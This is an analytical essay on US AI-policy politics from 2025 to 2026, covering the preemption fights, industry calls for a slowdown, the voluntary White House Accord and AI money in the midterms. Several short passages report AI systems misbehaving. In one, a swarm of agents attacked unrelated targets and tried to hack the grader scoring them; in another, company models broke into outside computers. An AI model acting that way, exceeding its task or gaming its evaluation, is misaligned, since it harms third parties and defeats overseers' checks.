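In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, which might have made SB 53 unenforceable. Supporters repeated the accelerationists' arguments about start-ups and China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills.

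The moratorium threatened so many unrelated laws that their defenders united against it. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, and about 260 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose it. Seventeen Republican governors objected that it would take away their states' power to protect their citizens. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted to keep laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. SAG-AFTRA and musicians' groups wanted to keep laws against copying performers' voices and faces, including one Tennessee passed in 2024.

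People who feared more capable AI had their own objection, that ten years was too long. Dario Amodei called the moratorium too blunt because AI might change the world within two years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, said she would oppose it if it came back. She argued that the provision violated states' rights and that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a decade. Greene, who belonged to neither the safety movement nor the tech industry, had combined two frames that rarely appear together.

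In late June, Cruz tried to split the opponents by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. The exemptions applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said this condition negated most of the concession. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

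The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted with the majority because by then he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted the other way. The vote might have been close if Blackburn had kept to her compromise. The opponents still fit Hajer's idea of a discourse coalition fairly well, and their shared story was that Washington was protecting tech companies from the states.

### Preemption by executive order

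The White House continued to push for federal preemption of state AI laws. In November 2025, Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose them, and that attempt also failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. The order criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name.

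An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to act. The order called for a federal bill to override state AI laws, with exceptions for some subjects, including child safety. It proposed no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Of the groups that had defeated the moratorium, only the extinction camp had been offered no concession.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations, which asked Congress for "a minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, an industry-backed campaign group, said the White House had left the framework open-ended so that it could include conservative activists' suggestions. Child-safety campaigners began pushing for it to include the strongest possible protections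 for children, while accelerationists pushed to keep restrictions to a minimum. Some of the child-safety groups that had helped stop preemption in 2025 were now negotiating the terms of preemption.

### Do broad coalitions block better than they build?

Federal legislation was also blocked before Trump returned to office. Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author studied AI policy under Biden using Sabatier's advocacy coalition approach and found two competing coalitions. "Innovation regulationists" took a libertarian position and wanted minimal rules, while "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The study compares the two sides' beliefs, resources and strategies, and concludes that the innovation regulationists succeeded in pushing policy toward limited regulation.

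They got the result they wanted from Congress. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes how Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in those four years, so Biden relied on federal agencies while the states wrote their own rules. But Congress fails to pass comprehensive laws on most subjects, so it is hard to tell whether a coalition won or this was ordinary gridlock. Four years is also short by Sabatier's standard of a decade or more. And, as in Wang's study of Congress, a single "ethical" coalition would hide the split between the present-harm and risk-focused camps. The AI Now Institute dates the change later, describing a "total reversal" in the federal position on regulation, with early signs only toward the end of Biden's term.

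Broad coalitions may find it easier to block legislation than to write it. A parents' group and an extinction campaigner could both oppose the moratorium, but to write a law together they would have had to choose between age checks and model audits.

The coalition that stopped California's SB 1047 was fairly narrow, consisting mostly of companies, trade associations and some Democrats in Congress. It beat a more varied set of supporters because it only had to persuade the governor. Stopping a bill is easier than passing one for almost anyone in the American system, since a bill has to survive several votes and a signature. Breadth did matter in the fight over the federal moratorium, because Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the moratorium's opponents needed Republican votes. They got those votes from legislators who cared about children, musicians and the powers of their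 states. Warnings about extinction alone probably would not have persuaded them.

A broad coalition also produced SB 53, and the coalition's breadth doesn't seem to have weakened the law. Wiener removed audits and cut the penalties for opponents and, presumably, for Newsom, not at the supporters' request. It helped that transparency was already the demand with the widest support across the camps. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected more laws of this kind and noted that comprehensive state AI laws had struggled against the industry and the federal government.

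Staying together may be the hardest part for a broad coalition. Each time supporters of preemption lose, they can return with a new bill that offers one group an exemption. If Congress wrote child-safety rules that parents' organizations liked, those organizations would have little reason to keep defending SB 53, which doesn't mention children, and they might take a number of Republican votes with them. Groups that fear losing control of AI would then have to defend the frontier laws mostly alone, and those are the laws that supporters of preemption most want to remove.

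## Autumn 2026, when AI company leaders called for a slowdown

Most technology industry trade groups opposed SB 1047, which failed in 2024. But in September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI development was moving too fast. Audiences judge a frame partly by who is speaking, so warnings about losing control of AI should have had a better chance that autumn than ever before. By early December, however, Congress had passed no AI safety law, and the main federal response was a one-page voluntary agreement.

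### The summer before the essay

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems.

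But the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, and did not ask anyone to slow down. They wanted an international effort because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Employees could sign the statement without accusing their employers of recklessness, which probably helped it attract so many names.

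The summer's most alarming incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Campaigners could now point to a mechanism by which AI might become dangerous, which the 2023 extinction statement had not given.

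Some of the autumn's political efforts began before any chief executive called for a slowdown, so the executives' warnings could not have prompted them. Senators were already negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and in early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, begins with the accelerationists' best argument, that people will die if AI is delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

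Two developments convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down anyway. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since roughly that summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable but just as badly aligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

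Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better research subjects, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
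2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. He considers this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike evaluators under a voluntary arrangement, bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

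The second step needs government help because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally challenging. He presumably means antitrust law, since regulators tend to be suspicious when competitors agree to produce less.

The essay frames the risk far more completely than the 2023 extinction statement did. It gives a cause (AI that builds AI, under commercial pressure), a remedy, a rough date and a reason to think action could work. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his own company, Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

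### How much the other chief executives endorsed

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) also counts Google's leaders among those calling for a slower race. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already backed the weaker idea of being able to slow down, which doesn't imply wanting to do so yet. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, named him in a comment on it as one of the leaders who had publicly supported that ability.

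The executives' agreement did not extend to legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate, while Anthropic was skeptical. Like many Democrats and AI safety groups, Anthropic feared that the bill would let the industry police itself.

This split is useful evidence about the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted lenient federal rules to protect its position would likely have welcomed the Senate talks. OpenAI's support fits that theory better than Anthropic's skepticism does, although OpenAI may have thought that only a modest bill could pass.

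The executives' actions also did not always match their words. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, then announced his own AI company that summer. On September 29, while Altman was on stage presenting products that would make AI more independent, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Months after those warnings, the company's models had started breaking into other organizations' computers. Basu (2026) describes the scene in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and adds that Altman promised to delay selling OpenAI shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

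### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump replied the day after the essay came out, while visiting Ireland. He blamed the new warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Basu. If that is true, any delay helps China. Amodei had already argued that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown, but Trump did not address the argument.

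David Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought frontier AI was advancing too fast, they could slow down on their own, without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that the companies didn't need Congress for this. He rejected an emergency moratorium, but said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main laboratories to hold a summit first.

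Sacks is right that nothing prevents a company from slowing down, and a company that keeps racing while it warns about the race invites suspicion. But one company's slowdown doesn't remove the danger from competitors that keep going. The executives brought expertise and inside knowledge to the risk-focused frame, but they also made it easier to rebut, because Sacks could tell them to slow down their own companies. He could not have said the same to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier.

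Some Republicans took the warning more seriously. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. He is the clearest case of a politician crediting the essay with changing his mind, although as a candidate in a swing state he also had to consider voters. Senator Josh Hawley was already investigating AI's "existential risk", and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

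### Doubts and demands on the left

Progressive critics mostly objected to who was calling for the slowdown. Karpf, who often analyzes tech executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had just made a profit two quarters in a row, and was telling investors that its products might compete for $30 trillion in revenue.

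Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but argues that even a sincere executive shouldn't decide how fast his competitors can move. This argument is stronger than the suspicion, common on the left, that the slowdown was a way to save money, because it holds even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei partly accepts the point in his essay, where he asks governments to require outside evaluators and to support any limits on speed. They disagree mostly about how much to trust companies until governments act.

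Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a planned share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because investors can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. But it does show that talk of extinction had spread since 2023, even into documents written for investors.

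Sanders and Casar went much further than any executive. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that the bill would reach systems already in use. Any ban on a technology that does not yet exist faces this difficulty, because the law has to describe the warning signs, and current systems may already show some of them.

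The bill, which has not become law, combines MIRI's remedy with Sanders's long-standing hostility to large companies. Most Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but not on what to do about it. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Asking for "safeguards" let them express urgency together and postpone deciding which policies to adopt, much as the signers of the 2023 extinction statement had done.

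### Why the Senate talks stalled

The bill with the best chance came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was also negotiating with Klobuchar. Accounts differ on what they were considering. Basu describes a narrow plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report of a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

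A power to block models was close to what Amodei wanted and went beyond anything in California's SB 53. Yet the people who most feared advanced AI were among those who doubted the bill. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made her concerns public on September 9. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

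A letter to the Senate on September 16 helps to explain the doubts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published it with a long list of other organizations. They asked for three things:

- The government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits should be mandatory.
- Congress should leave states free to pass stricter laws than the federal one.

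The draft that Reuters described clearly failed the last of these. It may also have failed the first, because a power to block unsafe models has little effect if the companies decide what counts as safe.

The letter also shows how far the risk-focused diagnosis had spread. It states that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signers include not only the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. In 2025 child-safety and consumer groups had supported SB 53 without having to mention extinction, but now they endorsed a warning about existential risk. The signers also accuse the companies of breaking the public's trust "time and again", which joins the risk-focused frame to the power frame. The groups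 attributed the change to that summer's incidents and to whistleblowers, and did not mention Amodei's essay.

The negotiators were also short of time. On the day of the letter, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Two weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who said he was "frustrated", blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said the committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the arrival of the new Congress.

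On the same day, September 29, Cruz stopped another safety bill. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

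One senator's objection was enough to block Warner's bill, so its defeat doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Senators often use the procedure for uncontroversial measures, and sometimes to make an opponent object in public. Warner presumably knew that an AI bill was unlikely to pass this way. He promised to keep pushing, but expected Congress to be away until after the election.

### The White House Accord

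While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, the White House hosted the summit Johnson had asked for. Trump met Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Their six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Basu and Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as running from safety controls and monitoring inside each company to reviews by outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. The idea is familiar in banking and accounting. If the engineers miss a problem, the internal monitors may catch it, and if managers hide it, the outside evaluators can tell the board.

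However, each layer depends on the willingness of the one above it to act, and the Accord sets no penalty for failing to do so. Kanchwala notes that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Two weeks earlier, safety groups had used nearly the same words to describe what they feared from the Senate bill.

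The Accord includes outside audits, which Scott Wiener had to cut from California's SB 53 to get it signed. It has no fines, whereas SB 53 kept them for companies that break their own safety promises. Companies apparently found audits much easier to accept when the results couldn't lead to penalties.

The signers disagreed about the meaning of the text. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and the text does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, as though the matter were settled. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

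### Renaming AI

On the same day as a safety pact, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, and he asked Congress to make the new name law. That morning he had introduced America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services, and vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

People who fear AI had used "superintelligence" for two decades to mean systems far beyond human ability. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" also includes a chatbot that helps someone renew a passport. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would cover the software on America.gov if the word were read in the government's sense.

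The order attached the most alarming word in the risk-focused frame to the accelerationists' promise of national greatness. No evidence shows that Trump meant to sabotage the campaign for a ban, and he may just have liked the sound of the name. But if Congress adopted the name, Sanders and Casar would have to keep explaining that they did not want to ban all AI, and their opponents would have little reason to help clear up the confusion.

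### From October to December

Democrats turned to separate proposals after the Senate talks stalled. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Cantwell published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, and on the same day a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. In November, Casar still supported the broad ban but called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress.

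Amodei, who heads a company worth perhaps $2 trillion, was also moving toward regulating recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider effort to pace the frontier. Arvind Narayanan, a leading incrementalist, also sees full self-improvement as a suitable target for regulation. The two of them and the socialist senator's ally had therefore reached roughly the same position for different reasons. They would still disagree about whether to forbid self-improvement or slow it down, and no bill combined their views.

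Amodei also did some of what Sacks had told him to do. Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but it may do little for safety by itself. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime and its rivals don't stop at all. If the estimate is even roughly right, it is a good answer to Sacks, since the company that took his advice most seriously postponed those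 capabilities by only a few days.

The White House followed up on the Accord on December 3. The six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has published them. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but public regulators inspect those auditors, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison.

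### What each group asked for and received

| Request | Result by early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company (Amodei) | Anthropic has begun working with them, and the Accord calls for outside evaluators | The companies |
| Common standards and speed limits in democratic countries (Amodei) | Standards for internal controls due in January, no speed limits | Nobody outside the companies |
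| Coordination with authoritarian states (Amodei, July statement) | A hotline with China for reporting incidents | The two governments |
| Government standards and mandatory audits (ARI letter) | Voluntary audits | The companies |
| No override of state laws (ARI letter) | Congress passed no override | State authorities, under their own laws |
| Federal testing and reporting rules (Thune and Klobuchar) | Talks stalled | Nobody |
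| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced, not passed | Nobody |
| A summit before any legislation (Johnson) | Held on September 29 | Not applicable |
| Companies slowing themselves down (Sacks) | A delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic | Anthropic |

Amodei mentions the hotline only in a footnote, where he credits the White House with establishing it during a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline is a small version of his third and hardest step. But governments prepare state visits months ahead, so the idea may well be older than his essay.

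The requests in the last two rows came closest to succeeding. Johnson and Sacks had asked for the least, and neither of their requests needed a vote.

### Won, absorbed or blocked

Trump never accepted the risk-focused diagnosis, even though the White House responded quickly. On September 13 he said the dangers wouldn't happen, and 16 days later he presided over the Accord, a safety pact that included outside evaluators. The speed of that response could suggest that the risk-focused frame won, as could the endorsement of existential-risk language by consumer and family groups. But Trump presented the Accord as proof that the industry could govern itself, which is a reason for the government to do less, and the same day he promised more AI, faster.

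The Accord fits better with the view that the White House absorbed the frame. Officials took evaluators, audits and the word "superintelligence" from people who feared AI, but left out every element that could have forced a company to stop. Sacks then treated the result as a substitute for legislation. Johnson, however, had ruled out quick legislation two weeks before the Accord. The Accord gave him something to show for that decision, but it can't be the reason the House didn't act, which counts against a strong version of this reading.

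Legislation failed mainly because a few people could stop it, and doubling the size of the ARI coalition would not have changed that. Cruz's objection was enough to defeat Warner's shortcut. Johnson controlled what the House voted on, and any bill would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

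Opponents with veto power only partly explain the lack of a federal law. The Senate bill never reached Trump, so supporters of regulation can't blame him for its failure. Republican leaders took part in the talks, OpenAI was in favor, and the draft reportedly included a power to block dangerous models. The negotiators all took catastrophe seriously, but they could not agree on who should write the standards or whether to give up state laws in exchange. Supporters of regulation had a good reason to hold out, since a weak federal law might have replaced stronger ones in California and New York.

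The autumn also offers only limited evidence of what powerful advocates can do, because the Hugging Face incident, the whistleblowers and the executives' warnings all came within a few months, and any of them might have produced the summit. The executives' warnings helped the bills less than one might have expected. Talks that had begun before Amodei's essay stalled after it, and the ban, which also predated the essay, gained no visible help from it. The executives' clearest effect was on the form of the White House's response. The president wanted a voluntary agreement, which depended on companies being willing to join, and six came and signed, including the one that had asked for binding rules.

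## Do frames decide policy, or do money, interests and events?

The outcomes of a single season like autumn 2026 have too many possible causes to sort out, so political scientists get better evidence by comparing many campaigns. The best-known comparisons outside AI seem at first to disagree about whether framing matters.

### Clear frames help, but frames rarely change

The main study in favor of framing is Cress and Snow's from 2000, which found that a clear diagnosis or remedy was the most common element in the success of homeless organizations. Thiem, who prepared the data for other researchers to reanalyze, lists six conditions an organization could meet: being viable, using disruptive tactics, having allies, having the city's support, offering a diagnosis (a diagnostic frame), and offering a remedy (a prognostic frame). Success could mean gaining representation, resources, rights or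 relief.

However, six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the study's 15 organizations can cover at most 15 of them. A group with staff and allies in city hall also has more time to work out what it wants, so a clear frame may partly reflect those advantages.

*Washington*, a 2007 conference paper on lobbying by Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, examined how often advocates manage to change a frame. To avoid picking famous successes, the researchers drew a random sample of lobbying groups and asked each lobbyist about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues and 315 interviews. After 18 to 24 months, they went back and asked whether the arguments had changed.

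Only four of the 98 issues acquired a new frame, and in three of those cases the old arguments remained in use alongside it. The one complete change, which no lobbyist had planned, was in the debate over a phone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies had been asking Congress to abolish the tax as outdated, until the economy weakened and legislators no longer wanted to give up $5 billion a year. Policies changed far more often than frames did, on 30% of the issues within two years and 40% within four. A review of the team's later book in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010) gives the same count of four new frames.

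Berry and colleagues think reframing is rare partly because opponents notice and fight it. Coalition partners also have to agree on any new message, and a lobbyist who returns to the same office with a different story loses credibility. One lobbyist said, "my reputation is my most valuable asset."

Their study can't show how much the original frame mattered, because most of the issues were already well advanced when the interviews began. It was also too short to catch slow changes. Berry and colleagues give the example of the death penalty, where years of exonerations gradually shifted press coverage toward the danger of executing innocent people. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a clear frame may help a group at the start even if hardly anyone manages to replace it quickly later. Most legislators were new to advanced AI in 2023, so early terms such as "frontier AI" may have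 mattered more than the slogans campaigners have tested since.

### Money and open windows

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the final report of the same team's project, found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. According to UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, the side with more lobbyists, more donations and a bigger budget won only half the time.

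Baumgartner told the magazine, "It's not that money doesn't matter." When a rich group campaigns for something, rich opponents often campaign against it, and existing laws already reflect what wealthy groups won earlier. Elected officials mattered more than lobbyists. Within two years, policy changed significantly on seven of the 12 issues where the president's administration opposed existing policy, but on only one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, but the contrast is still discouraging for anyone promoting an AI law that the White House opposes.

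The political scientist John Kingdon gave events a larger role in his 1984 theory, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes. Kingdon described three separate "streams": problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Policy changes when the three come together in a brief "window of opportunity", but most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that advocates may need to finish a proposal before anyone is interested in it, because attention soon moves on.

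Advocates know this and try to tie whatever they already wanted to the latest crisis. Berry and colleagues found that after the September 11 attacks, road sign makers asked for more federal money, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after another attack.

Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits the EU's AI Act well, since ChatGPT arrived during the negotiations and AI safety researchers already had a theory of their own. In autumn 2026, by contrast, the incident at Hugging Face got senators' attention before they had agreed on a bill. But Kingdon's theory is easier to apply afterward than in advance, because people can infer whether a window was open from whether the law passed. A fair test would require someone to name the window and the finished proposals before the vote.

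### What the AI networks spent in 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 are the first large test of AI money. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest industry network is Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network also aims to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules.

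Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit it funds from spending the gift on elections, although Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, hold the power frame and attack candidates they consider friendly to the industry.

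Published totals differ widely, mostly because they cover different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest, $250 million, which combines AI and cryptocurrency super PACs.

| Account | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | AI-focused super PACs, up to November 6 | $72.3 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| White | AI and crypto super PACs | $250 million |
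| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million |

White puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, matching Stan's figure. Stan took his figure from White's tracker, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Gage's smaller total comes from another tracker, which may count different committees. The final reports weren't due until December 3.

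Gage's breakdown is more surprising because the groups that wanted more regulation spent more. The safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million, while the industry side spent $27.9 million. That may understate the industry's effort. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, and the $27.9 million doesn't account for roughly $50 million of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, adds that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. Some of that $30 million may already be included in the $27.9 million, so the two figures can't simply be added.

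Sledge writes for the left-leaning Intercept, Gage runs a progressive-leaning institute, and White has long criticized the crypto lobby. Their totals come from federal filings, so their politics have less effect on the sums than on what they count as a defeat.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives $21.3 million as the total for both sides. Gage gives the same figure for Bores's supporters alone, so either she includes allied committees or one of the two has mislabeled the figure.

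Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's side appeared to win, although by Stan's figures it spent only about half as much as its opponents. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation. *A Kennedy scion loses* (Izaguirre and Peltz, 2026) describes a crowded and expensive race in which a member of the Kennedy family also lost. Because several candidates were well known, nobody can say how Bores would have done without the advertisements.

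Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about who won this seat. A state senator who saw millions of dollars go into defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Election results wouldn't show that effect, and bills that nobody introduces are hard to count. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". One early sign that legislators aren't being deterred is that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

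### Money and the Democratic wave

After the primaries the two networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular their industry was. If so, the companies' allies changed how they used their money in response to public opinion, before they could do much to change that opinion.

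Leading the Future entered three competitive races in November and lost them all. The biggest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the filings Gage used. By Gage's count, all 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. They defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

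*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Gage counts more than 40 House seats that they took from Republicans, but warns that the effects of the Democratic wave are hard to separate from the effects of money.

One way to separate the effect of money from that of party is to compare candidates who had the same sponsor but belonged to different parties. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in notable November races. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, though the same donors funded both. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat, whom the industry backed, won. These candidates aren't a random sample, because the list omits Leading the Future's many safe seats,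 but party clearly predicts their results better than sponsor does.

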